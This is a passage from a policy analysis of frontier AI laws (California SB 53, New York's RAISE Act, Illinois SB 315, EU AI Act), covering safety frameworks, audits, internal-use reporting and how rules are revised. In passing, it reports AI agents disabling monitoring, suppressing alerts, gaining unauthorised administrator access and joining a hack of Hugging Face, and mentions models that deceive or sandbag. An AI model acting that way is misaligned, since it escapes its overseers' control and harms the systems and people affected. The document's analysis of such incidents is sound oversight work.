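SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, and bans large developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Penalties depend on the violation's severity, up to a maximum of $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

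### Why the list keeps up

None of the ten topics specifies a benchmark, a training method or a particular safeguard. As in other management-based regulation, the law sets the topics and leaves the technical content to the developer. When researchers find a better way to test for a dangerous capability, the developer can rewrite the relevant pages without any change to the law.

The last topic has already proved useful. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The legislature's 2025 phrase about a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" fits these agents, even though nobody drafted it with them in mind.

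Two of the topics depend on technical assumptions. The one about weights assumes that weights are what a thief wants, but a rival can also learn a lot by distilling a released model, and some secrets about training methods may be worth as much as the weights. The one about thresholds assumes that a developer can tell when a model has crossed one, which Anthropic has found harder than it expected.

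### What the freedom costs

According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The July version still asked for more than the law that passed. Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and the degree to which outsiders could reproduce their assessments. A developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why it was going ahead. The enacted text, signed eleven weeks later, contains none of these requirements. The technology did not change enough in that time to account for the cuts.

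A bigger problem arises when a company decides to promise less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, became the template for many later frameworks. Its central pledge was to pause if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

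Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It had also expected tests to show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, but for some models the evidence could neither establish danger nor rule it out. Some of the strictest safeguards, especially security against government spies, seemed beyond what any single company could build. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023.

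These reasons deserve different weights. The difficulty with thresholds is a case of technical content going out of date, since a promise of the form "if the model can do this, we will do that" stops working when nobody can tell whether the model can do this. The argument about competitors is weaker, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and made the pledge anyway. It may still be correct, but a company with a great deal of money at stake is a poor judge of it, and any developer could use it to drop almost any expensive safeguard.

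Under SB 53 a rewrite like this is perfectly legal. A developer has to publish the new version and a justification, and Anthropic published both at once. In fact the pledge was probably never enforceable under SB 53, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its boldest promises out of the document that binds it. (The ban on false statements still applies to both, because it covers claims about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.)

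The EU's Code of Practice is a little stricter. Developers that sign it, as Anthropic did in 2025, agree to go ahead with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. But each developer also writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

### Does the duty last only because it asks for little?

SB 53 mostly leaves the level of safety to the company. A company could publish a framework saying that it will assess risks by whatever methods it considers suitable, apply the safeguards it considers proportionate, and release the model once its chief executive is satisfied. Spread over ten headings, this framework might well comply with SB 53, and it could still comply in twenty years, however much the way models work had changed. A rule that can be satisfied this way lasts partly because it requires almost nothing.

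A rule can be demanding and still stay current. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The term "unreasonable risk" would be no more outdated in 2035 than "framework", and the bill would have required a level of safety. However, officials and courts would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable for each disputed model, with few experts and little agreed science to help them. SB 53 stays current because it leaves the technical content to developers. It is weak because legislators chose not to set a level of safety, which they could have done while still leaving the technical content to developers.

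The duty does achieve something. Before SB 53, companies published safety information when it suited them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. SB 53 requires the report before or at release, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Readers can now compare two companies' answers to the same questions, but only roughly, because SB 53 sets no common scale and one company's "high" risk may be another's "medium".

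The duty to publish changes is probably worth more than it looks, because it lets researchers compare successive versions and see which safeguards have disappeared. Without it, a company could edit a web page and the change might go unnoticed unless someone had saved the old version. If four of the five leading developers dropped the same safeguard within a year and all four cited competition, that would be good evidence that the safeguard won't survive as a voluntary measure, and a legislature could then consider requiring it of every developer. A single developer citing competition would be much weaker evidence.

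Publication also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and in 2026 some of them tried.

### Holding a developer to its own words

The earliest public accusation came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached that risk level. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

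OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reports that, according to the safety report released with the model, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. On that reading, a model that was good at hacking but couldn't work alone for long would not need them.

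No public case has followed, so nobody knows how a court would read the framework. The text of SB 53 suggests two difficulties for OpenAI. First, the good-faith exemption covers false statements but not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty but would not automatically excuse a breach. Second, OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report. If the report changed what the framework required, OpenAI had arguably made a material modification and had to publish a new version with a justification. If it changed nothing, the dispute is about what the original words meant. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, but that instruction concerns the statute and may not help with a document the company wrote.

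This case also shows that companies have a bad incentive to make vague promises. A promise to add a particular safeguard by a particular date is much easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate measures". Stricter enforcement by the attorney general therefore gives companies' lawyers more reason to remove definite promises from the frameworks, which they can do at each yearly review.

The California Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public with its assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. Both allegations closely resemble claims under SB 53, but the laws listed on the complaint's title page are older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance.

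The likely explanation is the remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine and nothing else, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works and to hand over profits. The fines themselves are small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the figure of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted every one of the 80 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI acknowledged as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

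80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A single serious violation of SB 53 could cost more than that. (The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.)

OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations, and that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI itself reported rather than 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

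Even if the state can sue over misleading safety claims under an old consumer law, a company can avoid that kind of lawsuit by making no claims. SB 53 removes that option by requiring developers to publish a safety framework. Its duties expressly add to those in other laws, so what a developer writes in its framework may become evidence in a suit under one of those laws.

Private groups can't use SB 53 for this purpose. In November, four of them, including Public Citizen, instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

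A lawsuit may also bring out facts that no published document contains. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 incidents. SB 53's transparency reports would not have revealed the rest, since they summarise risk assessments and don't have to list what went wrong. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling first.

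### Which documentation fields go out of date

Besides the framework, developers fill in more routine documents about each model. In California this is a public transparency report, and in the EU it is the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form. A developer keeps the form up to date, passes some of it to companies that build products on the model, and gives the rest to the authorities if they ask.

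| Field | Where it appears | What could make the answer misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Both | Very little, though the answer for a general-purpose model tends to be vague |
| Restrictions on use | Both | Very little |
| Release date | Both | Developers that change a model every week |
| Kinds of output | Both | Agents, because "text" covers a poem as well as the commands that delete a database |
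| Architecture | EU form | New designs that share a name with old ones |
| Parameter count | EU form | Models that use only some of their parameters at a time, or use the same ones repeatedly |
| Training compute | EU form | Reasoning at run time, and distillation from larger models |

The documentation fields about use will probably stay meaningful longest. A ban on using a model to make weapons means the same thing however the model is built, and a customer in 2035 will still want to know which uses the developer permits.

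An accurate parameter count can still mislead readers about how much computation a model does. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Someone who compared its total with that of an older model that used all of its parameters for every token could overestimate V3's computation per token 18-fold. For a model that sends information through the same layers several times, as OpenAI's Astra partly does, the parameter count can lead to an underestimate instead.

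Deleting the fields that go out of date fastest would still be a mistake. An expert can learn a good deal from a model's architecture, size and training compute together, and can ask for a fourth figure when these stop being enough. A regulator also needs the training compute figure to check whom the rules cover, even if it has become a poor guide to danger. The useful part of SB 53's report is the risk summaries that large developers must add. The basic fields, such as the developer's web address, will last but reveal almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

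### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company can therefore use its most powerful model on its own code for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

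Agents have made that gap matter more. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, and a duty that starts at release would not have required a report on that model before or after the attack.

The same problem affects updated models. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The developer therefore writes part of the trigger for a new report as well as the content.

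SB 53 addressed internal use early, in 2025. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A model used internally from January to June and then released would appear in about two of these confidential summaries, and then in a public report. The duty doesn't mention agents or any other design, so it should still apply when companies change how they use their models.

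Its weaknesses have more to do with drafting:

- The developer may replace the three months with "another reasonable schedule" of its own, as long as it tells the office in writing.
- The duty covers "any assessment" the developer makes. A company whose framework commits it to few assessments will have little to summarise.
- SB 53 does not define internal use. A developer could argue that running a model in a hacking test is evaluation, and that evaluation is not use. If so, the summaries would miss the very situation that produced the attack on Hugging Face.
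- The summaries are confidential. The office must restrict them to staff who need to see them, and its yearly public report covers incidents only.

Even the office may not see these summaries in full. Goodwin, a law firm, reads SB 53's redaction rule as letting developers black out parts of them, although the statute refers to documents that a developer "publishes", and the summaries are confidential.

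The decision to keep internal-use assessments secret came late. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to post them on their websites. There are decent arguments for keeping them private. A frank assessment might show attackers which defences are weak, and a company that expects publication may write a bland one. But somebody then has to read the summaries and be able to tell a good assessment from a bad one. The office otherwise deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. It has started to acquire the expertise, and Michael Chen, who contributed to the report by Singer and colleagues, has since joined it. Outsiders can't judge how much the office does with the summaries.

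If California adopted OpenAI's August proposal, the state would require monitoring during training and evaluation, whether or not a test counts as use.

### What an audit adds

All the measures so far rely on the developer's description of itself. In an audit, an outside party examines the developer. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

In July 2025 the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed yearly audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that "the nascent industry of AI auditors" had time to grow. The proposal was dropped before the bill passed. In September 2026 the state returned to the subject with a different approach in SB 813 and AB 1405, which both began in 2025. The early version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The early version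 of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor. They dealt with who would be fit to do the work, which also matters because a duty to be audited achieves little if no competent auditor is available. Singer and colleagues also think California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing developers.

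An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety framework or whether the framework is good enough. Technological change affects the usefulness of these two checks very differently.

An auditor can check compliance with the framework without an outside standard, by looking for evidence that staff kept each promise. When the developer rewrites the framework, the audit changes with it. This would catch the sort of dispute that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, and probably sooner, because an auditor could ask to see the safeguards instead of inferring from published documents that they were missing. An auditor with access to internal logs would also notice if a company recorded 80 incidents and disclosed 27. But any weakness in the framework also weakens the audit. If a developer carried on without adequate safeguards, an auditor might have objected under Anthropic's old policy but might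 find no violation under the new one.

An auditor needs outside criteria to judge whether the framework is good enough, and those criteria will go out of date. A 2025 checklist might require that only a few named employees have administrator access to the systems that hold the model's weights, and that each log in with a physical key. In 2028 the auditor could confirm that all twelve employees have their keys and pass the company, even though its AI agents had gained administrator access another way. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to critical company systems. The checklist made sense when only people could misuse an account. Audits that rely on named tests would go out of date even sooner.

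American listed companies have needed a yearly independent financial audit since the 1930s, while the accounting rules that auditors apply have changed constantly. Since 2019, for instance, listed companies have had to record most long leases on their balance sheets, including many they could previously leave out. An auditor still using the 2018 rules would have approved accounts that omitted large debts. The rules were updated without changing the duty to be audited. But accounting had full-time bodies to revise its rules, and AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

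A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. If a developer releases a major model every four months, three generations pass between audits, and the auditor will report on any particular model after customers have moved on. Findings about the organisation stay useful longer. If staff skipped a required review in March because a launch was late, they may well skip it again in November, whichever model is involved. This is a reason to audit how a company makes decisions, using individual models as samples.

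Auditors also face a newer difficulty, the volume of work they have to review. An auditor could once read the minutes of a safety meeting and interview the people who attended. When AI systems do most of the work, the auditor will need AI tools to search the logs, and the best tools may come from the company under audit or one of its competitors.

An auditor's independence matters at least as much as the criteria for the audit. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent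 of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new system, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

The risk of catastrophe is much harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor would have more room to skew results in a client's favor, and people repeating the audit would have more trouble proving it. Losing a client could also ruin a small auditing firm, because there are only a few frontier developers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce the pressure to please clients, and neither measure depends on how developers build their models.

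## How the rules are revised

Accounting rules stay usable because permanent bodies keep revising them. The procedures for revising frontier AI rules are newer, and they differ in how fast they work, who controls them and which parts of a rule they can change. An outdated definition does little harm if someone can correct it within a few months.

### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Legislature told the department to consider:

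- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a preference for a federal definition if it suits SB 53's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will apply
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

No single test does well on all of these. Developers know their training compute early, but outsiders can't check it. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue, but it isn't known early. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be neither early nor simple, so the department will probably recommend another numerical threshold, in operations or dollars.

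The review also only requires the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" matched to the models at the frontier. Even if the department does this perfectly, the definition could leave out a small, dangerous model that is behind the frontier.

The legislature is free to ignore the recommendations. The vetoed SB 1047 was stronger here, since it would have had a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the bill's critics still thought it could become obsolete unless officials could add measures other than compute. The governor's expert panel took a similar view in June 2025. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes the panel's proposal for adaptable thresholds that would also consider a model's capabilities and how many customers use it.

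"Critical safety incident" is not among the three definitions. When Governor Newsom wanted to revisit it after the attack on Hugging Face, he used an executive order instead. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September he gave state agencies 59 days, until 16 November, to recommend changes. He asked them how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

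The resulting recommendations go beyond the three definitions. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour reporting deadline instead of 15 days, a wider range of reportable incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which SB 53's transparency report does not cover. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that none of this is binding without legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, a few weeks before Newsom hands over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

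### Evidence for the next revision

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Two yearly summaries are meant to supply some of that evidence. The Office of Emergency Services writes one on incidents, and the attorney general writes one on reports made by staff. Both go to the legislature and the governor, with names left out.

If the first incident summary lists no incidents, a legislator couldn't tell whether developers had no serious incidents, failed to report them, or had incidents that fell outside the definition. If it lists one or two, officials may have to remove most of the detail, because with so few developers almost any fact could identify the company.

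SB 53 partly remedies this by letting the office and the attorney general send individual reports to the legislature after considering trade secrets and security. A committee deciding how to reword a definition would probably learn more from one full report than from the yearly total.

New York's review starts a year later but can cover more. From January 2028, the office that runs the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to any part of the law, which could include a new definition of an incident, according to the New York State Senate's text. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed in May 2026, published by the Illinois General Assembly, contains a similar duty from January 2029.

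### Borrowing federal rules

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead of California's. Failing to follow them would violate SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that makes this declaration.

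Letting developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's saves them from reporting the same incident twice. It could also keep the requirement current without new state legislation, if federal officials update their rule. But it is unlikely to make reporting much stricter, because a developer that dislikes the federal rule can keep following California's.

The clause could reduce the evidence California gets. A federal rule can be designated even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to the state. If every developer chose to follow such a rule, the Office of Emergency Services might have nothing to summarise unless federal officials shared the reports they received.

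Under the Illinois Senate's version, following a designated federal rule could count as compliance with the whole Act, whereas California's clause covers only incident reporting. To qualify, the federal rule must also require independent audits equivalent to those in Illinois. The Illinois agency designates federal rules on its website, which should be quicker than California's process, where the office must adopt a regulation.

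### Changing a rule without the legislature

New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance industry. MultiState adds that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency.

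The department's power to issue regulations may prove more useful than California's yearly review. The department might be able to require developers to report break-ins during tests, even those that don't count as critical safety incidents, though a developer could argue in court that such a regulation went beyond the statute. The department can't change the 10^26 threshold, because the statute fixes it.

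The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the Act. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks for classifying models and to change what developers must document. It consults experts from the member states before adopting one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

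EU treaties limit delegated acts to the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission couldn't use one to create a major new duty. The AI Act also doesn't let the Commission change the definition of a serious incident. In both California and the EU, officials can therefore revisit who is covered more easily than what developers must report.

The EU's Code of Practice is easier to revise. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, especially as new standards emerge. But the Code is voluntary, so a developer could refuse a stricter version and try to show compliance with the Act another way.

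| Means of revision | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly review | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Three definitions of who and what the law covers |
| California's equivalence clause | Office of Emergency Services, then each developer | Whether federal incident reporting can replace the state's |
| New York regulations | Department of Financial Services | Details of implementation, and possibly extra reporting |
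| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Compute threshold, benchmarks and documentation fields |
| Review of the EU Code | AI Office, with developers and outside experts | Detailed measures for developers that sign |

### Waiting for standards

A legislature can also leave technical details to a standards body. The EU did this for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, which the AI Act regulates separately from frontier models. The Act sets broad requirements, and in May 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to provide the specifics by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

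In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of its Digital Omnibus package. They would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than a set date. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It moved them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028, as the National Law Review reported.

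The Commission blamed late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. It argued that without a delay, companies would face higher costs than the Act intended. These were real problems, but business had other reasons to want a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and the missing standards gave them a strong argument for it.

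The duties for general-purpose models still began on time in August 2025. The Code of Practice had come out three weeks earlier, so developers couldn't easily claim they lacked guidance on how to comply.

SB 53 depends less on standards. A large developer must describe how it incorporates them into its safety framework, but it must write the framework even if no useful standards exist. Illinois may have more trouble because the Senate's version requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, and it's unclear whether frontier AI will have any by then.

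California's November recommendations would rely on standards much more heavily. According to UA.News, the state would set standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed private organisations would turn them into tests. Such an organisation might replace an outdated test within weeks, but it might also choose a lenient one to please a client. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The recommendations suggest that officials consider assigning the evaluations themselves.

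Setting up such a system takes time, even when the governor speeds up the work. California enacted its laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that, on Newsom's accelerated schedule, the state must publish criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish key work on the auditor register by December 2027.

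### Revoking a rule in a day

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The Commerce Department could change this threshold without going to Congress. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports but never finalized it.

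President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duties after less than 15 months, for reasons unrelated to technical change. California, New York and Illinois then adopted the same 10^26 threshold in their own laws, which a president can't revoke.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal funding. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed some of their legislation, but the order didn't stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

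The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bring the states' approach into federal law and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). During those three years, states might be unable to correct those laws even as developers released several more generations of models.

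The features that made Biden's threshold easy to update also made it easy to abolish. A statute is harder to correct, but a new administration can't abolish it immediately.

### Replacing one outdated test

Suppose a rule requires developers to run FrontierMath Tier 4, and on 1 October 2026 officials decide to replace the test, which by then is nearly solved.

Changing a test in a statute requires a sponsor, agreement on a new test, votes in both chambers, the governor's signature and an effective date. If the test is in a regulation, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments, perhaps revises the draft and takes more comments, and then adopts it. If the test is in a standard, a committee has to agree on a new version. When the law cites the standard by its date, officials must also change the citation.

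Past revisions give some idea of the time involved.

| Precedent | Period measured | Time | The new test would apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Announcement to first duties | 7½ months | May 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Start of drafting to publication | 9 months | July 2027 |
| Amendment to New York's RAISE Act | Introduction to effect | 12 months | September 2027 |
| China's generative AI standard | One version to the next | 20 months | June 2028 |
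| New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies | First draft to main compliance date | 21 months | July 2028 |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Request to November 2025, when they were still unfinished | 30 months | After March 2029 |

The two statutes are among the faster routes for revising the rules. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that sponsors announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dates its final passage to 29 May, 16 days later. New York's amendment took 80 days from introduction to signature, based on the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both cases, most of the delay came after the governor signed.

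But these were unusually easy votes. Illinois modelled its bill on laws in other states, and Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers acted "at the urging of industry lobbyists". New York's governor and legislators had negotiated before the amendment was introduced. A disputed bill can take years or fail, as SB 1047 did.

The agency figure probably overstates how long it would take to replace a single test. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the RAISE Act, was rewriting much of its cybersecurity regulation and took comments on two versions. Replacing one test might take about five months: two to write the draft, two for comments and one to respond. In an emergency, New York agencies can also make a temporary rule that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 90 days.

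The replacement will be ageing during all of this. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 each lasted 14 months. If officials choose an equally difficult new test at the start of the process, and models improve at the same pace, its remaining useful life is:

- after a five-month regulation: 14 − 5 = 9 months
- after a 12-month statute: 14 − 12 = 2 months
- after a 21-month regulation: none, because models would have nearly solved it seven months before it applied

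Officials could avoid much of this loss by leaving the choice of test out of the law. The law could require developers to use a current test from a list kept by an agency, and give them 30 days to start using a new one. Revising the list would still take expertise, but it wouldn't require a new law each time.

### Who should have the power

AEI objects that technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This objection is strongest when only a legislature can amend the rules. Letting an agency amend them weakens the objection but has drawbacks.

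The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which discusses the bill before its amendment, objects that the bill strengthens executive agencies at the expense of legislative oversight. This concern is more serious when an agency decides which harms matter than when it chooses between two mathematics tests. Elected legislators can decide that a developer must report break-ins and leave an agency to update the list of technical details.

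Delegation also makes the law less predictable. A developer might begin a training run below the threshold, only for officials to lower the threshold before the run ends. Applying a new threshold only to runs that start after its announcement would solve this, though a company that heard about the change early could start a run in time to avoid it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns against a definition so broad that it burdens relatively harmless models. An agency could quickly correct such a definition too.

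Critics of delegation also worry that companies will influence the agency, because companies know the technology better than the agency's officials do. But companies influence legislatures too. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, New York's final law weakened developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. An agency that publishes the comments it receives and explains its response to them may be easier to monitor than negotiations between a governor and legislators.

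An agency without experts may leave its powers unused, or adopt whatever the companies suggest. New York charges large developers to fund its AI office. California's law has no such provision, according to MultiState. The fees could help the office hire people who understand model testing, although the state would still have to compete with the developers' salaries.

A legislature worried about a future administration could let the agency add reportable incidents but require a new statute to remove any. The list would then survive a change of government, but some entries would become useless over time, and developers would have to keep reporting those incidents until the legislature acted.
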